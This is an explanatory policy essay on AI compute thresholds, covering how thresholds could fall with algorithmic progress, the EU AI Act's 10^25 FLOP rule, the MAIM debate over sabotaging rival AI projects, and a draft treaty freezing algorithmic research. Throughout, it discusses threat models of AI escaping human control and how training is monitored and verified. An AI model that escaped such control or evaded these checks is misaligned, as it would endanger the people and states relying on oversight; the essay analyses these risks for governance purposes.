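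If only chips improved, the ordinary firm would need about 18 years to reach the capability and the university group 32. The compute needed would stay at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a fixed threshold just below that would keep working, though the authorities would have more developers to watch each year.

The example also shows the performance effect. When the ordinary firm reaches the dangerous capability after 4.2 years, the leading company can train a model with 100 times as much effective compute for the same $70 million it spent at the start.

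Pilz and colleagues see this lead as an opportunity for defense. In the example, the leading company gets the capability about three years before the ordinary firm. Governments could require the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities and share what it learns. The company could also use its better models to protect others, for example by finding and fixing security flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them.

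Whether this works depends on the type of danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields may favor the attacker. For example, even an excellent model for predicting protein shapes might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model. They advise governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of such capabilities and of AI that nobody can control. The lead can also shrink if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget has given little advantage since then.

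A worldwide ceiling would take away much of this lead. If all developers had to stop at the same amount of compute, the leading company would not have a much better model to defend others with. This would not matter if the ceiling kept everyone below the danger level. But if one state secretly trained a model above the ceiling, the states that complied would face an AI more capable than their own. An exempt institution such as MAGIC would reduce that risk, but other states would then have to trust it.

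In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same algorithms, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. They then relax each assumption. Budgets have grown fastest at the leading companies. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Growth like this would bring the leading company to the dangerous level sooner, but it would not change how much compute the capability requires.

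Secrecy is a bigger problem for anyone setting a threshold. In 2019 OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but it released almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. If the best developers keep their methods secret, g may be higher for them than for everyone else. A threshold that falls at the publicly known rate would then be too high for the companies most likely to reach the danger level first.

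Finally, developers can get a capability without training a model, by downloading one whose maker has released its parameters or by stealing one. A declining schedule doesn't address this unless, like Miotti's draft, it also covers possession.

### Why the threshold might fall more slowly, or rise

Heim and Koessler describe two ways to keep a threshold up to date. A law can set a fixed number and assign a regulator to revise it, as the American order and the AI Act did, or it can include a rule that changes the number automatically. One rule they mention would tie the threshold to the most training compute any model has used so far, and another would set it at a tenth of that amount.

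Both of these rules would have raised the threshold. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a threshold tied to the largest model would rise from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. A declining schedule with a g of 3 would lower it to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the same two years, leaving it 144 times lower than the threshold tied to the largest model. So before lawmakers can make a threshold automatic, they have to decide whether to identify the most advanced models or keep all models below a fixed level of danger.

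Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold, because people still understand so little about which models are dangerous. A formula expresses their view that g is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold has to fall. Suppose the effective compute of the most capable AI that society can safely tolerate changes by a factor of d each year. The threshold should then change by a factor of d/g each year. If g is 3, the threshold should halve every year if d is 1.5, stay the same if d is 3, and rise if d is greater than 3.

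But g is an upper limit only if d is at least 1. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that malicious users of AI could become more numerous or more capable. If that made society more vulnerable, d would be less than 1, and the threshold would have to fall faster than g.

Their reasons for lowering the threshold more slowly, or raising it, concern domestic regulation, where a company that crosses the threshold has to report to the government and test its model. It is less clear how well these reasons apply to a deterrence threshold, especially if the danger is an AI that nobody can control.

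The main reason to raise a domestic threshold is better knowledge. Regulators set it cautiously because they do not know what the next models will be able to do. Companies then train and test models above it, and if these prove harmless, regulators can stop asking for reports on others of that size. A ban cuts off this evidence because nobody may train the models. Miotti's draft would let the future agency lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such AI safely, but rival states would also have to believe the evidence. New knowledge could also show that models become dangerous at a lower level of compute than people thought.

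Better defenses against AI-assisted hacking are another reason, and this one also applies between states. It applies less clearly to an AI that escapes human control, because stronger computer security might delay such a system without making it safe. For that danger, the threshold could rise only if researchers learned to control more capable models.

Heim and Koessler also point out that risk depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well institutions cope with attacks and accidents. A country with few capable terrorists and a good emergency service can tolerate more powerful AI. These factors matter much less for a government project to build superintelligence, because the builders may lose control of it even if they have the best intentions.

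The last reason is the burden on small developers. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, startups and academics have to comply with rules meant for the largest companies, and the government has more developers to supervise. Cheaper chips have a similar effect even if the threshold stays where it is. Heim and Koessler accept that raising the threshold to spare small developers means accepting more risk. A government might reasonably accept that risk when crossing the threshold only leads to paperwork and tests. With a deterrence threshold, raising it would allow the projects that the threat was meant to prevent. Still, a state cannot credibly threaten thousands of projects it cannot monitor, so the number of developers limits how low a deterrence threshold can go.

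Most of the case for a slower fall is therefore weaker for a deterrence threshold than for domestic regulation, but the case for human judgment is no weaker. An automatic schedule requires a value for g, and Heim and Koessler note that by 2024 researchers had published only a few studies of it and had not agreed on which performance test to use. Companies may also be reluctant to release the figures a regulator would need, because these could reveal how far their algorithms have advanced. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Rival governments would probably be even less willing than companies to share such figures.

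Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. At a g of 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by only about 17 percent in two months, so a threshold would become much less outdated between reviews than under Miotti's yearly meetings. However, a regulator can review its own rule far more easily than dozens of states can renegotiate theirs.

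### Europe's threshold of 10^25

The AI Act shows how slow revision can be even with a single regulator in charge. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks, but it can try to show that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A badly chosen threshold therefore does limited harm under the Act, whereas a state that bombs a data center because of one cannot correct the mistake.

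Article 51(3), on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, requires the Commission to amend the threshold. It can do this through a delegated act, a rule that needs no new law but can be blocked by the European Parliament or the member states. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, and says the threshold should reflect the state of the art. Heim and Koessler suspect the reference to hardware is a misunderstanding, since more efficient chips only make computing cheaper.

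Article 51(3) does not specify whether the compute threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of capability. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the threshold should move with them, which means raising it as long as the largest training runs keep growing.

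In July 2024, only one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10^25 FLOP, although outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4. The following summer, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, despite calls for one from experts and governments. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

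The Commission faces pressure like that on the export ceilings of the 1990s, when ordinary workstations began to exceed a limit meant for supercomputers. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and as of late 2026 the Commission appears to have left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If training efficiency had tripled each year since late 2023 (g = 3), matching a 10^25 FLOP model from that time would take only about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. The threshold would then miss some models with the capabilities of 2023, and it would also be too low to single out the most advanced models.

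## 2025: deterrence by threatened sabotage, and whether a moving line can deter

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a dangerous AI project would risk sabotage rather than the paperwork and tests that follow from crossing Europe's threshold. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built AI far beyond human ability, because a state that controlled such a system could dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them.

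The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by being able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would instead sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished. The airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed would have enforced an international ban, but the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty.

### Which projects would provoke sabotage

The strategy's main example of a destabilizing project is an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from today's research, in which AI assists people. The strategy also lists critical capabilities, including expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks. States would try not to attack data centers that only run consumer services.

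A state would begin with espionage. If it found a destabilizing project, it could secretly degrade the training runs, then attack openly with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centers. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild attacks gives the rival a chance to back down.

None of these triggers is an amount of computing power. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges the United States to warn rivals that any destabilizing project will provoke retaliation, but doesn't specify how large such a project has to be. Computing matters to the argument mainly because it makes sabotage possible. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers too large and hot to hide underground easily.

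As of late 2026, no government appears to have announced a compute threshold that would trigger sabotage or an attack. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organization RAND, judges in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China yet expects the kind of sudden defeat that would tempt it to attack.

### The search for a line that a rival can see

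Several critics argued that MAIM could not work without a clearer trigger. *Refining MAIM* (Abecassis 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, sets out conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and its rival must be able to see the crossing and to say clearly where the line is. David Abecassis, who also worked on the institute's draft treaty, thinks an intelligence recursion fails these tests because it might move too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

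Even a slow recursion might have no clear beginning. Researchers get a little more help from each new AI model, so a state could approach full automation in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing," as does *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025). In a comment under that essay, one of the strategy's authors replied that red lines "can evolve over time" and that governments can talk to limit misunderstandings. Rivals would still have to learn where a line had moved.

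Abecassis also finds the strategy circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with the spying and hacking that states can already do, and to lead to inspections later. This answers the objection only if spies can identify dangerous projects well enough to make the first threats believable.

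The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) disagreed about whether red lines are useful, and their comments suggest why a better line is hard to find. One warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." A compute threshold is an extreme case of both, since compute measures danger only roughly but a rival can estimate it from outside.

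Abecassis recommends much earlier lines, drawn at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, because a rival could observe and stop these activities. He would accept that states would then forestall advanced AI altogether and lose some of its benefits for a time. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a recursion would come too late to serve as a trigger, the inspections built for MAIM could help states enforce earlier lines.

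But counting chips can mislead. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American spies who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that lets China get ahead with ordinary hardware. His example of such a surprise is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers partly credited better algorithms for its low cost, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

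If a compute threshold falls more slowly than g, the rate at which training becomes more efficient, the rival will miss dangerous projects. If the threshold falls faster than g, the rival will treat more harmless projects as threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that the race to superintelligence would create this problem with or without MAIM. That may be a fair defense of their strategy as a whole, but it doesn't help a government decide which data center to attack. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned that each side would watch the other so nervously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

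### The case for leaving the line where it is

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear strategy, noticed that enemies often limit a war without negotiating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that they settle on stopping points that stand out to both sides, such as a river or an old border. Both armies can recognize "no poison gas" as a limit, but allowing a little would leave them to argue about how much, where and against whom.

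Compute thresholds start at a disadvantage because they are limits of degree. The best reason to think they stand out is that governments and treaty drafters have mostly chosen powers of ten. At g = 3, yearly cuts would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^25 and then 1.1 × 10^25, numbers nobody would settle on without a formula.

Later work on red lines suggests how a rival would exploit this. The political scientist Dan Altman argues in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) that states in a crisis often gain ground by working around each other's red lines instead of crossing them. Lines that are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify are the most vulnerable. A falling compute threshold seems to have all four weaknesses, though neither Schelling nor Altman was writing about compute thresholds.

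Suppose two states agree that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP should fall with algorithmic progress but disagree about g, the factor by which training efficiency grows each year. After one year, the line is at 3.3 × 10^25 if g is 3 and at 1.7 × 10^25 if g is 6. A state that trains a model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP can claim to have respected the limit, and its rival can dispute this. The ratio between the two lines doubles every year. A state that wanted to advance by small steps could do so within the disputed range and could always cite a study that supported its value of g.

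Imperfect spying makes the problem worse. If a rival can estimate the size of a cluster only to within a factor of two either way, the largest plausible figure is four times the smallest. With a fixed line, this uncertainty matters only for clusters near the line, but a line that falls threefold a year eventually comes near every cluster. The rival can then narrow the date when a given cluster crosses the line only to a window of about 15 months.

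Changing the threshold repeatedly may also weaken the sense that crossing it is wrong. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people see training AI as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as outrageous, and that this would have to change for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to shift once governments understand the danger. Even so, the public seems more likely to come to accept a ban on building superintelligence than a ban on exceeding 3.3 × 10^25 operations this year.

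### The case for moving it

A fixed line eventually permits what it was supposed to prevent. If a state threatens to sabotage any run above a tenth of the dangerous level, then at g = 3 it takes about two years before its rival can train the dangerous model without crossing the line. By then the threat may be worse than no threat, because the state that made it has implied for years that smaller runs are safe from attack.

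*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett argues that a training threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it, and cites estimates of g from 3 to 60.

Algorithmic progress also helps a project recover from sabotage. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11 percent of the chips in an AI cluster and g were 3, better algorithms would make up for the loss in under six weeks. Destroying two-thirds of the chips would set the project back by only about a year. Neither Abecassis nor his critics make this calculation, but it strengthens the case for acting on smaller projects,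 before a rival has more chips than it needs.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the wider objection by arguing that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop the project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and it may choose less threatening methods. If it continues anyway, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

Whether the line must fall also depends on the danger it is meant to limit. Another comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that the threat to a state comes from the gap between its own AI and its rival's, not from how capable either one is. If so, algorithmic progress that both sides share is no reason to lower the threshold, because it leaves the gap unchanged. A secret advance on one side would widen the gap, but a threshold based on public estimates of g would not reflect it. The risk of losing control of an AI, however, depends on how capable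 the AI is, even if every state has the same model. So a state that fears domination could accept a fixed line for longer than one that fears losing control.

States could also lower the threshold rarely and in large steps. At g = 3, a tenfold cut every 2.1 years would keep up with algorithmic progress, and every new threshold would still be a power of ten. Each step would have to start a hundredfold below the danger level to keep at least a tenfold margin until it ended. Participants in the MAIM debate have not proposed this. It would give rivals fewer occasions to dispute the threshold and more time to get used to it, but each cut would put many more clusters above the threshold at once.

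### A data center that the line overtakes

The published debate leaves out what happens to a cluster that was legal when built but exceeds a later limit. Suppose two rival states have agreed that neither will run an uninspected cluster larger than 12,000 H100-equivalents, and that the limit will fall by two-thirds each year. A company in one of them builds a cluster of 10,000. It costs about $310 million, at about $31,000 a chip, the 2025 price implied by the draft treaty's figures. A year later the limit is 4,000, and the cluster is two and a half times that size even though the company has added no chips.

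Schelling distinguished deterrence, which warns a rival not to start something, from compellence, which pressures a rival to do something or to stop. He thought compellence was usually harder because it needs a deadline and because a government that obeys has visibly given in. Each time a compute threshold falls, anyone who already owns a cluster between the old limit and the new one must be compelled to comply rather than deterred from crossing the limit.

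The owner could dismantle part of the cluster, removing 6,000 chips now and about 2,700 more the following year, when the limit falls to 1,333. It could instead split the cluster into three of about 3,300 chips each, which would be legal for a year. The rival would then have to make sure that nobody reconnected them or used them together for one training run over ordinary networks. If the owner sold the chips abroad, a different government would have to deal with them.

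If the agreement allows larger clusters under inspection, the owner could declare this one and keep using it to run existing models. Inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one, and Barnett warns that the hardware methods for this need to advance beyond prototypes. If the rival did not trust these methods, the owner could, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let the rival check that they had no power. The rival would also learn from the declaration exactly what to attack, and Arnold notes that watching a competitor's project is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. Still, an owner who only wants to serve customers would probably lose much less by accepting inspection than by giving up most of the chips.

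Finally, the owner's government could defy the limit. It could say that the cluster is used only to answer customers' questions, that nothing about it has changed, and that the rival's estimate of g is wrong. It could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The rival would risk such a response over a data center it had accepted a year earlier.

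The rival has no easy response either. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that small attacks can signal that a state has crossed a line, and argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. But if a cluster's cooling system fails for no apparent reason, its owner learns little about this year's limit. A secret attack can still cripple the cluster, but the attacker would probably have to admit to it in order to enforce the limit.

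It could wait for evidence that the owner was training a prohibited model. This would avoid attacking a harmless business, but it would require good spies inside the company, and a hardware threshold was supposed to reduce the need for them.

Or it could exempt existing clusters. If the limit started at a tenth of the dangerous size, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have a twelfth of the computing a dangerous project needed. If training runs stayed the same length, better algorithms would close that gap in 2.3 years at g = 3, or 1.4 years at g = 6. An exemption could therefore last a year or so without much danger, but not for the life of a data center. Exemptions would also encourage companies to build as much as possible before each cut.

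Barnett acknowledges that leaders may be unwilling to commit to military force, but adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule abroad. That seems plausible when the target is a secret project to build superintelligence, but much less plausible when it is the first cluster made illegal by a formula that lowers the limit each year. If the rival does nothing about that cluster, other owners will have less reason to take the next year's limit seriously.

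### Announcing the schedule or keeping rivals guessing

Advance notice can make demands to give up chips rarer. If the two states had published their schedule several years ahead, the company would have known before it ordered the chips that 6,000 of them would soon be over the limit. It could have built a smaller cluster or placed the chips under inspection from the start.

Publishing the schedule also has drawbacks. Developers who know the date of each cut have a reason to rush their largest runs through before it. The schedule also commits the states to a forecast of g. If they assume g is 3 and it is actually 6, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years, and correcting it will look like breaking a promise. A sudden cut could also give away a secret, since a state that demands a lower threshold than public evidence supports may have found a better algorithm.

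Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have said that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating," and no rival seems willing to test them. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable," and tax law, which avoids them, is unusually fragile in Hendrycks and Khoja's view. But they think a rival would learn almost nothing from a threat to attack any country that builds "AGI," so they want governments to keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments.

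A state that kept its compute line vague could lower it as algorithms improved without announcing a number or defending an estimate of g. A cautious developer would also stay well below the lowest plausible figure. But a company can't easily plan a $310 million investment around a limit it has to guess, and a less cautious government might guess too high. Vagueness also makes it easier for the threatening state to attack a commercial competitor and call it self-defense.

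Scher and colleagues made the threat of force explicit in their draft treaty for similar reasons. They write in the notes that such an agreement could leave the threat unstated, as comparable agreements often do. But they think deterrence works better when the incentives are clear, and that a written rule can help prevent misuse by specifying when force is acceptable.

A state can say exactly where the line is without saying how it would respond to a violation. Abecassis describes American policy on Taiwan in roughly this way. The United States does not say exactly what it would do, but everyone understands that a large-scale Chinese attack would trigger a response. With a falling compute threshold, the state would publish the next few limits and their dates but leave open whether it would respond to a violation with sanctions, hacking or a strike. If the limit fell below the size of a rival's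 existing cluster, the rival would at least know that the cluster was over the limit, and the state would not have committed itself to bombing it.

By 2026 some of MAIM's critics wanted to avoid threats of sabotage altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, with no single moment that would justify a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a rival may hold back from attacking if it becomes more confident that the United States would not use advanced AI to overpower it.

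Mazarr also wants the United States to make its AI infrastructure harder to destroy, partly by hiding and dispersing it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise favor a more resilient AI industry over threats to disrupt a rival's. Greater resilience might make a first strike less tempting. But hidden and dispersed chips are harder for a rival to count, which would make any compute threshold harder to enforce, whether it fell or stayed the same.

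## November 2025: a draft treaty that would freeze research, and who may change the number

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published a draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It would gather most AI chips in declared facilities, whereas Mazarr would hide and disperse them. Inspectors could watch the chips in these facilities, and other states could disable them if the agreement broke down.

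Scher and colleagues also propose the unusual approach of restricting the research that produces better algorithms, instead of lowering the threshold every year to keep up with them. If that worked, the efficiency rate g would stay close to 1 and the threshold could stay where it was. If it worked only partly, someone would still have to lower the threshold, and the draft treaty lets either the United States or China veto the change.

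### The limits and the reasons for them

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size cost about a million dollars in 2025. Several of that year's openly available models were trained with slightly more compute, including DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expected models to be harmless with the algorithms of the time.

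They also left room for progress before the treaty took effect, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined would take one or two years. At g = 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP after that wait would match a 2025 run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about as much as the models just above the limit used, or a little more. At g = 6, it could match a 2025 run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The institute suspected that the true rate was much higher than threefold, so the margin may be smaller than the g = 3 estimate suggests.

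A reader commenting on MIRI's post about the thresholds pointed out that 10^24 is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the one in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Governments might therefore see it as extreme. States have agreed before to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made its members scrap dozens of warships.

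The AI treaty is less strict in this respect, because it wouldn't require anyone to delete a model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The treaty couldn't stop people from using these, so it limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP to prevent large modifications.

Developers would need permission for each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would have to show the treaty's technical body their code, data and estimated compute use. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also examine the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying behavior.

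The treaty would require no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that level, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless. Unlike Miotti's draft, the treaty counts all operations, whatever their numerical precision.

Finally, owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of this size would need an estimated one week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming the chips run at half their rated speed and use 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues think the limit may have to fall to 8, but they started at 16 partly because smaller clusters are hard to find.

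### Freezing the algorithms

The argument for restricting research starts with the size of the smallest clusters that inspectors have to watch. If training becomes three times more efficient each year (g = 3), that size has to fall by two-thirds every year, as the training limit does.

MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, from May 2026, estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A limit that started at 16 H100-equivalents would therefore reach ordinary home computers in 3.5 to 4.6 years at g = 3, or in 2.2 to 2.8 years at g = 6. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it worked. They also worry that an entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no threshold would catch it.

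Article VIII of the treaty therefore restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or dramatically reduce the compute it needs, on methods for spreading training over many sites, and on better AI chips and ways of manufacturing them. An international office would classify each restricted project as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or banned. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and they would have to stop anyone within their borders from doing it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

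For runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would enforce the freeze by checking, before a run starts, that the training code uses only methods on an approved list. Developers could keep using methods they knew when the treaty began, but a new method in the code would be evidence of illegal research. A developer could still train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but it would be only about as good as a model trained with that much compute at the start of the treaty.

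Nobody checks the code below 10^22 FLOP. The institute admits it is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the old algorithms, and that 10^22 is not enough with any algorithms people develop illegally. Another reader of its post thought that 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day, might be enough. If so, a freeze would come too late, and the reader argued that governments should not base their plans on enforcing a limit that low.

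How long the second bet holds depends on how well the research ban works. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. If illegal research kept improving efficiency threefold a year (g = 3), a run of 10^22 FLOP with the new methods would match one of 10^24 with the old methods after 4.2 years. If the ban slowed progress to 20 percent a year (g = 1.2), that would take 25 years. Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades. The ban would have to keep progress below about 26 percent a year for the gap to last even twenty years.

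### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that it is necessary here because AI improves through both more computing and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, even if they have to be fairly broad within it. That seems optimistic for chip manufacturing, since some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips.

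The ban could also slow research on safety. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports slowing AI down but wants to use the time to study how to make real AI systems safe, with AI doing much of the work. Joe Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, including some training above 10^24 FLOP. But they call it an irresponsible gamble to count on AI to solve the safety problem, because AI might become capable enough to help only at a level where it can no longer be trusted. The disagreement is largely about whether there is a level at which AI is both capable enough to help and trustworthy, and a treaty that stops development well below that level would prevent researchers from testing this.

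Carlsmith's other main objection is that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips. If such research continues in secret, any computing that escapes the treaty becomes more powerful every year. He therefore doubts that states could sustain a halt for decades, especially since any of them might withdraw after a change of leadership.

Scher and colleagues answer that few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not help other countries build weapons.

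The numbers are less reassuring beyond that core group, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions know at least the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, particularly if they were working on a different kind of AI. However, the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that efficiency improves more slowly for small models than for large ones. If so, secret researchers with small clusters would have trouble finding the improvements that matter most.

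Watching researchers this closely could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the alternative is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that perhaps one to ten people control. Inspections also create a commercial risk. Carlsmith worries that international bodies would struggle to approve AI projects without countries learning one another's algorithms. The treaty forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but they would still have read the code. A company whose best method was secret when the treaty began would presumably have to reveal it to get it onto the approved list.

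Counting researchers also assumes that people do the research. An AI that could develop better algorithms by itself would let its owner make up for a shortage of chips. Scher and colleagues reply that this is a reason to stop before anyone trains such a system. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgment no longer holds up well, since by late 2026 AI is doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

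The treaty would let owners keep running their existing models. If some of these can do useful AI research, inspectors have to know what the models are being used for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. When inspectors cannot rule out prohibited work, the treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off. For the most capable models, this might mean losing the benefits that were supposed to make the treaty acceptable.

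### Who may lower the number

Because some research may continue despite the ban, the treaty includes a procedure for changing its limits. The Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, does the daily work. An Executive Council sits above it and at first consists only of the United States and China. Other powerful states might join later.

Suppose researchers outside the treaty publish a method that needs only a seventh of the compute. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can lower the training thresholds and the cluster limit the same day. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council decides by consensus, so if either country refuses, the previous, higher limits return.

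Thirty days may be enough to respond to an emergency, but it does little to address steady gains in training efficiency. At g = 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by only about 9 percent in that time. Any lasting reduction in the threshold therefore needs the consent of both countries.

Scher and colleagues see consensus as a strength because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. That is true as long as the research freeze holds. If algorithms keep improving, the same threshold will allow more capable models to be trained, and a state that wants to keep training can block a lower threshold by withholding its consent.

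However, the veto matters less for the largest legal runs. Both countries' inspectors have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, so a state that failed to get a lower threshold could still refuse its rival's runs one at a time. The rival would probably retaliate, but the deadlock would reduce training. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval and nobody checks their methods. The same is true of undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, as long as their owners stay below 10^22 FLOP. Illegal research would make these limits obsolete first, and a single veto can stop them from being lowered.

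The Director-General might also struggle to show that a cut was necessary. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models from declared runs to see what a given amount of compute now achieves. But runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved methods, and a state with an illegal method has no reason to reveal it to inspectors. So the tests could show almost no progress while secret research advanced quickly, and a reluctant council member could cite them to justify refusing.

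A state that lost this argument would have few good options. Its complaint would go to the same council. The treaty allows states to sabotage or attack prohibited projects, but a training run that obeys the restored limit is legal, unless the state can argue that it breaks the treaty's general ban on work toward superintelligence. The state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters. All members would meet for a review every three years, but at g = 3 the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall 27-fold in that time. Even after a review, only the council could amend the treaty.

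Deadlock may be rarer than this suggests. Carlsmith points out that a country afraid of losing control of AI may not want to race even if it could. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 or 60 percent if one country rushes to build superintelligence, depending on which gets there first, but 10 percent if neither does. Each country may prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Two governments that had signed this treaty would presumably share the fear of losing control, but they could still disagree about g, and either might suspect that the other wanted to lower the threshold for commercial reasons.

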